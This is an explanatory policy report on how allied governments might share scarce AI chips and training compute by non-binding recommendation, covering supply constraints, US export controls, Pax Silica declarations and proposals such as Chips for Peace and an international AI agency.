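# Sharing scarce AI training compute among allied governments by non-binding recommendation

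## What is scarce, and what it means to recommend a share

Sharing AI compute by recommendation is a proposal for allied governments to divide a short supply of AI chips on the advice of an international committee. Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, measured in either arithmetic operations or chips of a stated type. An AI chip is a processor for that work, together with its high-speed memory. The committee, or allocating body, would collect each government's stated needs, compare them with the expected supply and recommend how much each should get. Governments would not be legally required to follow the recommendations. As a precedent, the International Materials Conference recommended how countries should divide metals and sulphur from 1951 to 1953, and it had no other power.

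A body that recommends how to share a good has work to do only while that good is scarce. As of December 2026, both the companies that make AI chips and those that buy them say chips are scarce. There is less agreement on whether chips or electricity limit new compute more, and on when the shortage will end.

### Training compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A training run is the continuous computation that produces or substantially improves one model. It can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. The chips constantly exchange results, so they need fast links, which usually means putting them in one place. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests, which doesn't change the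 parameters. One answer takes almost no computation compared with a training run, but requests keep arriving, and the total computation grows with the number of users.

The same chips can train models and serve them to customers, because both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. A company can train on a cluster in March and serve customers from it in April. This complicates any attempt to share out training compute in particular, because a government that receives chips can use them for either purpose, and it is much harder to observe how owners use their chips than how many they bought.

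The unit of work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, one addition or multiplication. Nvidia's H100, an older chip that still serves as the yardstick, performs about 10^15 of them a second at its peak. Real training falls well short of the peak, since chips spend time waiting for data, and 40% utilisation is a fair working figure. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. So for 100,000 such chips:

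100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

With 20,000 chips, the same run would take 450 days, by which time competitors would probably have moved on to the next generation of models. The owner could instead stop after 90 days with a run one-fifth the size. A country's share of chips therefore limits both which models it can train and how many.

Since chips differ, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents. A chip with three times the computing power of an H100 counts as three. The conversion is rough because it ignores memory and the links between chips, which both affect what a cluster can do.

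### From wafer to power line

AI chips are made from logic wafers, silicon discs that a factory prints with circuits and then cuts into dies, the pieces that do the arithmetic. Nvidia and AMD design chips but rely on other companies to make them, mainly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC fabricates roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a study of the shortage by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. TSMC makes both Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's TPUv7 on its 3-nanometre process (the number names a generation, and smaller is newer).

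High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the logic dies, in stacks of memory dies that feed the processor data quickly enough to keep it busy. It matters most when a model is answering users, because the speed of an answer depends heavily on how fast the chip can move data through its memory. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate the memory industry. According to CNAS, a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard memory, so shifting production towards AI reduces the memory supply for phones and laptops by more than it adds for AI.

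Packaging then joins dies and memory on a shared base. TSMC leads here as well, with its chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS) technique. NDTV's *As AI Pushes Growth Of Semiconductors, Chip Packaging Gets Competitive* reports that Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and the cloud companies all rely on it. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, expects 26 million high-end cloud AI processors to ship worldwide in 2027 and TSMC to package 85.8% of them, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導*. TSMC does all of its advanced packaging in Asia, so even chips made at its Arizona factory have to go to Taiwan before they can be used.

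The finished chips go mostly to cloud companies. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. An allied government that agreed to take older chips would still leave fewer new ones for other customers, because both use the same wafer capacity, memory and packaging. CNAS notes that when sales of the older H200 to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin.

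The chips then need a building with servers, cooling and network links, and the building needs power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates how long a major operator takes to get from project approval to running chips. The rough medians are 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The paper also estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and more than 200 megawatts of power in December 2025.

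### Why chips became the tightest limit in 2026

In 2024 and 2025, companies that wanted more compute most often lacked power for their data centres. CNAS argued in May 2026 that chips had become the main constraint, citing several kinds of evidence, some stronger than others.

Much of the evidence that chips are scarce comes from executives' statements. Sam Altman of OpenAI, TSMC's chief executive C.C. Wei and a product director at Broadcom, which designs Google's AI chips, all named chips as a constraint in early 2026. They know the business, but chip sellers benefit when chips seem scarce, and AI companies can use a shortage as an explanation to unhappy customers.

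Rental prices are harder to exaggerate. Computing power normally gets cheaper every year, yet renting an H100 cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years before. The data firm Silicon Data's index for the newer B200 rose from about $4.40 an hour in January to over $5.04 in mid-March. These increases are good evidence that compute is scarce, but they don't show which input is missing, because a shortage of powered buildings would raise rents just as a shortage of chips would.

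Factory and memory figures suggest that chips are scarce. TSMC ran its 3-nanometre lines at around 70% of capacity in early 2025, and since late 2025 it has run them near or above 100%, partly by putting off maintenance. Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked for more capacity and TSMC turned them down. Google reportedly could not raise production enough to meet its 2026 targets. Some prices for DRAM, the standard working memory from which HBM is also made, rose more than 600% in 2025, and AI now accounts for most DRAM demand. For years AI companies got wafers and memory by outbidding phone makers, but production of AI compute has more than tripled each year, leaving little supply to take from other buyers.

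Supply has been slow to respond because a new factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, and because the manufacturers had recently lost money on the last boom. During the pandemic-era shortage, customers placed double orders to be sure of getting some chips, and the chipmakers built for demand that turned out not to exist. TSMC and the big memory makers then spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, although those were the years when they needed to build for 2026 orders. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real.

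CNAS uses this evidence to argue against selling chips to China, so the shortage suits its case. But the price and capacity figures come from trade analysts and company accounts, and later reports support them. *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reports that in June Wei listed power, chip capacity, equipment and upstream suppliers as bottlenecks. *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’* (Morales, 2026) reports that in the same week he promised shareholders stable prices but warned that meeting demand would take "a long time". A seller that doesn't raise prices enough to bring demand down to supply has to choose which customers to serve, so it is already allocating scarce capacity.

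Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, found from supply-chain sources that TSMC was still short of 3-nanometre, 2-nanometre and CoWoS packaging capacity in mid-September, although packaging had seemed to be easing in the spring. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said demand still exceeded supply. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* put the company's commitments to buy components and capacity at $390 billion, up from $279 billion three months earlier. Nvidia attributed most of the increase to multiyear contracts for memory. On 4 December, at the groundbreaking for TSMC's fifth Arizona factory, Wei joked to customers that he had no more wafers to share. Mint's *‘No more wafers’* reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, followed him on stage and asked for more.

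### The case for power

Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the best case that electricity is still decisive. They modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and found that the time needed to get a site running matters more than any other outside factor they varied. A one-year delay costs an American site about $550 million, out of a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion, while doubling its electricity price costs $441 million. On these numbers, it is worth paying at least twice the American price for power to get a site running a year sooner.

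ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* cites a June report that builders had started on only half of the American data centres due to open in 2026. Microsoft was still naming energy as its main worry in late 2025. The limits on power and chips also interact, because a company that expects to be short of power orders fewer chips, and chipmakers then underestimate demand and build less.

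TSMC has an unusually strong reason to get this right, since its factories would sit idle if the data centres never opened. On its October earnings call, it said it had checked its customers' finances, construction and power supply, and that demand still exceeded supply. It has also sent staff to the United States to look at sites. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, a Korean report on the call, adds that Asian chip shares were falling at the time over doubts about AI spending, so TSMC also had reason to reassure investors.

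The financial model ranks places to put a data centre. It provides little evidence about what limits the world's supply of chips, so full factories and memory prices should count for more there. Worldwide, chips look like the tighter limit for 2026, and probably for 2027. For a single country, the tighter limit may well be powered data centres. If the German median of 42 months is roughly right, a German right to buy chips next quarter is worth little unless Germany already has a powered building to put them in.

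### How long the shortage may last

Forecasts of when chip supply will meet demand have been slipping. In April 2026, Wei said it would not happen until 2027. In October, according to 박, TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. ServerNews, citing The Register's report on the same call, wrote that TSMC declined to answer directly whether the wafer shortage would get worse. The accounts agree that demand exceeded supply and that TSMC was trying to narrow the gap.

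TSMC has nearly 20 chipmaking and packaging plants in development and expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027, as Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reported. Its second Arizona factory should reach volume production in the third quarter of that year. Two more 3-nanometre factories in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, are due in the first half of 2027 and the first half of 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). But CNAS cites a report that customers had already booked TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity through 2028. The memory shortage could last even longer, until 2030, according to the chief executive of SK Hynix.

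The shortage could also end early. Reported demand includes any duplicate orders, which customers also placed after the pandemic, and nobody outside the companies knows how many there are. If investors lost patience with AI spending, orders could fall within a few quarters while new factories kept opening. It is reasonable to plan for a shortage through 2027, and into 2028 for memory, but anything later is close to guesswork. If governments spent two years negotiating an allocating body, chips might be easy to buy by the time it first met.

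### Who has the compute now

In 2025 the United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute and the European Union less than 5%, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. That leaves a little over 20% for everyone else, including China. The usual figure for China is about 15%, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) by Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim. They added up computing power by country as of March 2025, using a dataset of some 500 large clusters that they compiled from public information. They estimated that the dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world total, and undisclosed clusters are unlikely to be spread evenly across countries. The Chinese figure is especially uncertain. All these numbers predate most of the construction of 2026.

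They count compute by its location rather than by who controls it. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and many of the chips America exports go into data centres that American firms build and run abroad. A body that counted by location would credit a host country with chips its own researchers may never use.

The gaps in computing power among allies are very wide. All the publicly reported major AI data centres in Europe combined appear to have less computing power than the one cluster Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major operating site in public records for Australia, Italy or South Korea.

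### The terms of a recommendation

An allocation is a division of a scarce quantity among claimants for a set period. Suppose a group of allies expects a million H100-equivalents to be available to its members next quarter, but the members ask for a total of 1.5 million. One government says it needs 120,000, which is its claim. The body studies the claims and concludes that this government should get 80,000. This is its entitlement, the quantity it may obtain in the period. The government still has to buy or make the chips, and the entitlement lapses if it can't pay for them or has nowhere to run them. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, 80,000 chips provide about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days.

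The body sends the governments a recommendation, which is a proposal they have no legal duty to follow. A binding treaty is an agreement between states whose obligations are enforceable under international law. This legal difference does not reliably predict behaviour, since states sometimes break treaties and sometimes follow advice exactly. Compliance here means conduct that matches the recommendation or obligation, whatever the reason, so a government that stays within its entitlement because it ran out of money has complied. Legitimacy is separate from compliance and means that the people and states affected accept the body's right to make its recommendations.

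A supplier state is one whose territory, companies or export licences control the making or sale of AI chips or their essential parts. Taiwan is a supplier state through TSMC, and the United States is one through Nvidia and US export rules. The United States also leads Pax Silica, a partnership with allies on semiconductor supply. A recipient state depends on supplier states for its chips. Some countries are both. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make memory without which there would be far fewer AI chips, but the country has no publicly known large AI cluster.

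Of the resources the body might divide, new chips are the easiest to count, because they pass through few factories and often need an export licence. Owners replace servers every three to six years, so one quarter's allocation affects a country's compute for years. But new chips would arrive slowly, because buyers have already reserved much of the output under long contracts, and the recipient needs a building with power to run them.

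Sharing time on existing clusters requires no construction. A foreign laboratory could in principle rent the 216 million chip-hours needed for the run in the earlier example from a cluster that is already running. But it would need them in one block, on chips with fast links between them, so small gaps in other users' schedules would not be enough. Most of the large clusters belong to companies, so a government that accepted a recommendation to share cluster time would have to buy the time or press the owner to provide it. The host keeps the hardware throughout and can end the arrangement.

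Access to finished models is the easiest thing to share, but it provides the least. The recipient gets answers from a model someone else trained, on terms the owner can change. Even this access is limited, because serving users takes the same scarce chips. In March 2026, Anthropic tightened the limits on its Claude models at peak hours to manage demand. Model access may be enough for a ministry that wants help with translation or software, but a government that wants a model trained under its own control, on data it will not send abroad, needs chips or cluster time.

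## How chips are divided among countries today

Chipmakers choose which customers to supply with AI chips, and the United States government decides which foreign buyers need its permission. Each country's share results from these two sets of decisions, and no international committee sets it. The US government once issued a regulation with numerical limits for most countries, but it never enforced those limits.

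### Contracts and queues

A cloud company that wants chips next year usually has to order them well ahead, because the chipmaker must first reserve wafers, memory and packaging. Nvidia's $390 billion of purchase commitments are such reservations. They often involve money up front, and Nvidia has told shareholders that it secures supply by placing orders it can't cancel and paying premiums and deposits. These terms protect the supplier against cancellations like those that followed the pandemic and give the buyer a right to future output.

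Such contracts favour buyers with plenty of cash and predictable demand. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres can commit for several years, while a ministry usually works from an annual budget and may have to hold a public tender before it signs.

Suppose a chipmaker expects to deliver a million H100-equivalents next quarter and has already promised 850,000 to a few cloud companies. All other buyers compete for the remaining 150,000. If a committee recommended 80,000 for one country, that country would need more than half of the remainder, unless some of the large customers agreed to wait.

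Even with contracts in place, the seller must still decide who gets chips, because deliveries slip and new buyers keep arriving. In February 2024, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts that the company tried to allocate fairly and saw no point in sending chips to a customer whose data centre wasn't ready. This rule is sensible, and an allocating body would probably need a similar one. But Nvidia decides who is ready, and a disappointed customer can't appeal unless its government can use a priority-order law against the company.

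How chips are divided among countries depends on who buys them. The largest customers are American and build most of their data centers in the United States. Nvidia and TSMC don't have to decide how much compute a country such as France should have.

### What an export licence decides

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled good to a particular buyer. For AI chips, the main licensing office is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. It has wide authority because American companies design most AI chips, and because US rules also cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia may need an American licence even if it never enters the United States. The exporter applies, naming the buyer and the intended use. BIS can approve the sale, refuse it, or approve it with conditions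 such as inspections.

A licence, like an entitlement, sets the most a buyer may obtain but doesn't supply any chips. A committee would have to make its entitlements add up to the expected supply, whereas BIS considers applications one at a time, and nothing makes the total it approves match what the factories can produce. A buyer can therefore hold a licence for chips that nobody will sell it this year. Buyers in close allies need no licence, but they wait in the same queue.

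Until November 2026, exports of advanced chips to about 40 countries needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Japan, the United Kingdom and most of Europe were not among those countries. Exports to companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries also needed licences, wherever in the world the chips were sent.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, a regulation that is probably the closest any government has come to setting national shares of AI compute. According to Freifeld's summary for Reuters, it divided countries into allies that could receive unlimited chips, a large middle group that could receive limited numbers, and countries of concern that could receive none.

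The first tier had 18 allies and partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany and France, but only ten of the European Union's 27 members. Poland and Greece are in NATO, but the regulation put them in the second tier along with Israel and Switzerland. The second tier also included the United Arab Emirates, India and Singapore, which objected to the idea of having to stay at least a generation behind the most advanced technology, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

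The limits used a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 16,000. Each second-tier country could import 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. Running together for 90 days at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, these chips would provide about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the compute used by the training run in the earlier example.

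There were several ways around the limit:

- A government that signed a security arrangement with Washington could double it.
- Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year by one buyer did not count towards it.
- A company that met American security standards could apply for a much larger allowance of its own.
- Approved cloud companies could build in second-tier countries if they kept at least three-quarters of their computing power in the first tier and put no more than 7% in any one second-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

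The last of these mattered most for where compute would end up. *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, describes the rules as meant to keep much of the construction in the United States and send most purchases through a few American cloud companies.

The Framework set limits without measuring need, so India had the same basic limit as Iceland. It also did not guarantee supply, so a second-tier country could have been permitted its full 50,000 chips but found none for sale.

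Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. Some accounts, including one by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), treat the announcement as the end of the rule, but Legal 500 describes it as a decision not to enforce. BIS did not formally remove the rule until 19 November 2026, when it noted that the rule "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). There is therefore no evidence of whether countries would have kept within their limits, or how much smuggling and lobbying the limits would have caused.

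### The draft of March 2026

The Commerce Department had promised a simpler replacement. In late February 2026 it sent a draft to other agencies for comment, and Reuters obtained a document describing it. The United States would base its requests on how many chips the buyer wanted to install.

| Size of installation | What the draft would or could require |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 chips | A licence, or an exemption if the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer accepts software that stops them from being linked into a cluster |
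| Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Up to 200,000 chips | Possibly visits by US export-control officials as well |
| 200,000 chips or more | Possibly investment in American AI data centres, or security guarantees |

The condition on small installations would have ruled out training a large model, which needs linked chips. A university or small national laboratory that wanted a training cluster would have had to forgo the exemption and get a licence.

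The draft rule would have removed the exemption that the Diffusion Framework gave close allies. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), it covered exports to anywhere in the world. Saif Khan, a former Biden official now at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that such a rule could help stop chips from being diverted to China. But he thought its licence requirements were much too broad, and worried that the administration meant to use them as leverage in negotiations with allies. The investment condition supports his concern, since building data centres in the United States does little to stop chips in Europe from reaching China.

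The department withdrew the draft on 13 March. An official told Reuters that it had only been a draft and that all the reported discussions were preliminary. A former official said the withdrawal was due to disagreements within the administration. The rule that BIS eventually issued in November had a different purpose and did not limit how many chips a country could import.

### The Gulf agreements

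The Commerce Department had said in March that it was considering how to formalise its approach to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Both had agreed to invest in the United States in return for chips, and Saudi Arabia had already given the kind of government assurances the draft described.

In May 2025, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least until 2027. A fifth of them would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, and the rest to American companies building data centres there. The UAE also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home.

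The first approvals for Gulf companies were much smaller. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, about a third of the yearly number the May report gave for G42. A GB300 has at least twice the computing power of an H100, so each approval was worth at least 70,000 H100-equivalents. That was still more than the Diffusion Framework's basic limit for an entire second-tier country, which was about 50,000 over three years. A security arrangement could have doubled that limit, and a company that met American security standards could have applied for more.

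At a summit in Washington in June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the US and the UAE were working closely on what they call the AI Acceleration Partnership, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

These agreements set chip quantities, so they are more concrete than anything the wider alliance has produced. They also favor Gulf states such as the UAE, which can invest heavily and get a site running in about 22 months. A government with less to invest would have little to bargain with, however good its plans for the chips. During a shortage, chips for Abu Dhabi come from the same factories that supply everyone else, but no other importing government takes part in the negotiation.

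### What Pax Silica's members have promised

Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain partnership, includes many of the governments that an allied allocating body would need. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by a Washington think tank, lists seven founding signatories in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* also includes the Netherlands and the UAE among the launch signatories. ITIF's list is more likely to be right, at least about the Netherlands, which signed in June 2026.

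India joined Pax Silica in February 2026 and Finland joined in April. Roberto Viola, the head of the European Commission's technology department, signed for the European Union at the State Department in the last week of June. XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*, based on a Polish news agency report, dates the signing to Tuesday, 23 June. *Suomi osallistuu tekoälyä ja luotettavia teknologiatoimitusketjuja käsittelevään Pax Silica-huippukokoukseen* (2026), from Finland's economy ministry (TEM), gives 25 June. Germany, Greece and the Netherlands signed that week too, and by August there were 25 signatories. Taiwan attended the launch as a guest, and the Atlantic Council, writing before the June accessions, described it as a partner that had not signed. This is a serious gap for any plan to divide chips, because Taiwan's TSMC makes most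 of them.

The December declaration is short and mostly records shared beliefs. On access to technology, the signatories say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of advances behind the AI economy. The full stack includes chips, and elsewhere the declaration also mentions the most advanced AI models. The signatories say only that they will try, and the declaration doesn't define a trusted partner, name anyone to decide who qualifies, or give quantities or dates, so a supplier state could refuse every request for a year and still say it had tried.

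The European Commission has confirmed that the declaration is a political statement with no legal force, according to a Euronews report cited in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026). Tao writes for the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper hostile to the initiative, and his article also reports French complaints that the partnership is one-sided. However, the declaration's wording supports the claim that it has no legal force.

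The Atlantic Council says that signatories will get "concierge" services when they buy American AI products. These services might help a government find a supplier or complete the paperwork, but they don't give it priority for chips. Foreign companies also appear to be ineligible for the US programme that assembles packages of AI products for export, which makes the programme less attractive to partners.

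Governments also signed a separate statement on AI opportunity at the June summit, and 35 countries had signed it by August. It commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

On 15 November 2026, ten of the participants signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Pajhwok Afghan News' *US, nine allies sign pact to secure AI supply chains* (2026), relaying other outlets, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to join a week later. The declaration, printed in full in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls AI "super intelligence", with a footnote explaining that for some participants the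 term simply means artificial intelligence. According to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*, the US government adopted the term after an order by President Trump.

Most of the new declaration is about protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The technologies include the goods, knowledge and machinery behind AI supply chains, and the infrastructure includes ports, energy systems and communications networks. The members call safeguarding both "a shared endeavor". Access comes up only in the preamble, where the members recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies".

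The main practical step is the decision to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five, on:

- policies that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in key sectors
- cooperation on the AI supply chain
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of AI

Helberg said the agreement would help members share information on where their supply chains need more diversity, according to Business Today. An allocating body would need some of the same information, along with forecasts of chip production and each government's claim. The supply chain group would be the natural one to collect these figures, but the declaration doesn't include this in its duties.

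A government that has signed both declarations has agreed to try to give trusted partners access, to treat protecting AI supply chains as a common task, and to take part in working groups. Neither declaration divides chips among members or sets up a procedure for doing so, and neither provides for a secretariat, a vote or a way to settle disputes.

### How far allies can rely on access

Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* argued that the real test would be whether partners' access to chips and other hardware changed in practice. Singapore's access changed the next day, 16 November, when BIS released a new rule requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica and had just signed the San Francisco Declaration.

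BIS's main concern was that Chinese companies could rent, in foreign data centres, the chips they weren't allowed to buy. Under the central control, as explained in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts this threshold at about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's computing among them. BIS added the five countries because it saw a higher than normal risk that chips sent there would be diverted.

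American companies are an exception. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that recipients with headquarters or a parent company in the United States can receive chips in the five countries without a licence, as long as the seller reports the shipments. An American cloud company in Singapore can therefore get chips more easily than a Singaporean rival. The rule also affects two other signatories of the San Francisco Declaration, the UAE and Israel. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that shipments to the UAE need a licence unless everyone involved has prior approval, and that Israeli chip designers can't qualify for the "authorized" status open to designers from many other allied countries. Without that status or a separate approval, the factories and packaging companies that make their advanced chips need an American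 licence to deliver them.

The rule requires licences but doesn't ban sales to data centres in allied countries. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* quotes the Commerce Department as saying it still wants to promote American technology abroad for legitimate commercial purposes. The rule is open to public comment for 60 days, so its details may change. Even so, membership of Pax Silica did not exempt Singapore. The US government judged the risk of diversion for itself, and its rule took effect on 19 November, four days after the declaration.

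The United States has treated finished models similarly. In July 2026, under the headline "Trump puts allies on notice", Axios reported on American restrictions on allied access to frontier models, the most capable AI systems. A government that had planned to rent access to an American model instead of training its own now has warning that the United States can withdraw this cheaper option too.

At a conference in Paris in early December, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe should invest where depending on others was riskiest. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that the French AI company Mistral and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, plan to develop computing capacity in Europe. The data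 centres would be under European control, but for the next few years they will probably have to use chips designed by American companies and made by TSMC.

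## Proposed international bodies for sharing compute

Researchers have proposed several ways for allied governments to share AI compute, most of them more demanding than Pax Silica's promise to try to provide access. Two would let countries buy advanced chips only if they regulated AI. Three would have governments build large clusters together, and one would open American government supercomputers to Britain and Australia. None would set up a committee that only recommends how many chips each country should get, although together they contain most of the parts such a committee would need.

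### A coalition without an organisation

The loosest proposal is a "compute coalition" of democracies, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues argued for after building a financial model of data centres. The United States would lead it, and its partners would include Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and India. Gulf states would also take part, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn against relying on them, noting that Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026. The coalition would need no formal international structure. Governments would form groups to suit each task, perhaps two countries for a minerals deal or the G7 for a tax agreement.

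Members would mostly share the work of building data centres. The authors expect American construction to run short of power and to meet growing local opposition, while allies have spare land, electricity and capital. The proposal includes common testing rules for AI developers and a fast track for allied investors, so that national security reviews don't hold up joint projects. Companies would still decide where to put the chips.

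Only one passage in the paper comes close to proposing that allies share chips. It suggests export rules that favour coalition members, like the AI Diffusion Framework but perhaps negotiated with allies instead of imposed on them. In return, members might follow common data-centre security standards. The paper doesn't explain how negotiators would set the limits or settle a disagreement. It also recommends caution about governments directing supply. For scarce grid equipment such as transformers, it advises officials to help manufacturers produce more before ordering them to prioritise certain customers.

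A coalition like this could start immediately, since it needs no treaty or secretariat, but it has no procedure for deciding between two members that want the same chips. The paper predicts that the countries that bring fast permits, clean power and capital will have the most influence, which would leave a government with little to offer in about the same position as it is now.

### Chips for countries that regulate AI

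O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed that the United States and its democratic allies use their control of chips to win wider agreement on AI safety. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing nuclear technology. Members would make three commitments:

- to regulate the most capable AI systems at home
- to share the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise miss out
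- to keep chips, large amounts of cloud computing and dangerous models from countries outside the agreement

Most states willing to accept these terms could join. The benefits might be subsidised use of finished models, computing capacity for running them, technical training or cash. O'Keefe wants the recipient states to lead in identifying which they need. He doesn't promise them chips for training their own models.

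Governments would negotiate safety standards through a central organisation, and each would then write them into its own law. The standards would not bind states directly, and O'Keefe compares them to the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Inspectors and other members would check whether each country met the standards, and a country that fell short could be expelled and lose its supply of chips.

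Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a similar exchange in more detail, modelled on nuclear controls. An International AI Agency would write safeguards and check that countries followed them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. Members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts nuclear exports to states that don't meet IAEA safeguards. A country that later met the safeguards could buy again.

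To comply, a government would have to regulate its largest AI developers. Belfield expects such rules to cover warning the government before a very large training run, protecting the model from theft, reporting on big data centres, and letting independent testers examine the model before release. The government would also have to track its chips.

He would build the agreement on existing export controls. Suppliers would first give each advanced chip an identity number and log its sales in a registry, which could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would then inspect a random sample. Later chips could carry hardware that helps confirm their location. One method sends the chip a coded message and times the reply, which takes slightly longer if the chip has been moved far away. Members would start withholding chips from countries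 without adequate AI rules only after all these steps.

Neither scheme sets how many chips a compliant country may have. Compliance, like an export licence today, allows a country to buy chips but doesn't guarantee that it will get any. If suppliers want to reward regulation while chips are scarce, they need to offer a place in the queue for chips as well as a licence.

### Is conditional access a good idea?

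The argument for it is that the threat of losing chips gives a government with lax AI rules a reason to tighten them. Lax rules may attract data centres and skilled people to a country, while other countries share the harm if a model trained there proves dangerous. Belfield calls such a place a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. A small group of allies could carry out the threat because many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each item that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 worldwide, by the count he cites.

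He adds that countries can't usefully stockpile chips, because new generations quickly overtake old ones. This is true for a country that wants to train the most capable models, but one that only wants to run existing models could manage for some time after a cut-off, since its servers would still work.

One objection is that the suppliers, who decide who gets chips, could waive the safety condition for a country that offers something they want more. In 2024 Belfield named the UAE and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers without effective rules for frontier AI, and thought they might resent limits on their access. The Gulf agreements a year later tied chips to investment in the United States rather than to such rules, and the withdrawn draft rule of March 2026 might have done the same elsewhere. If governments can get chips by investing, few will agree to regulation in exchange.

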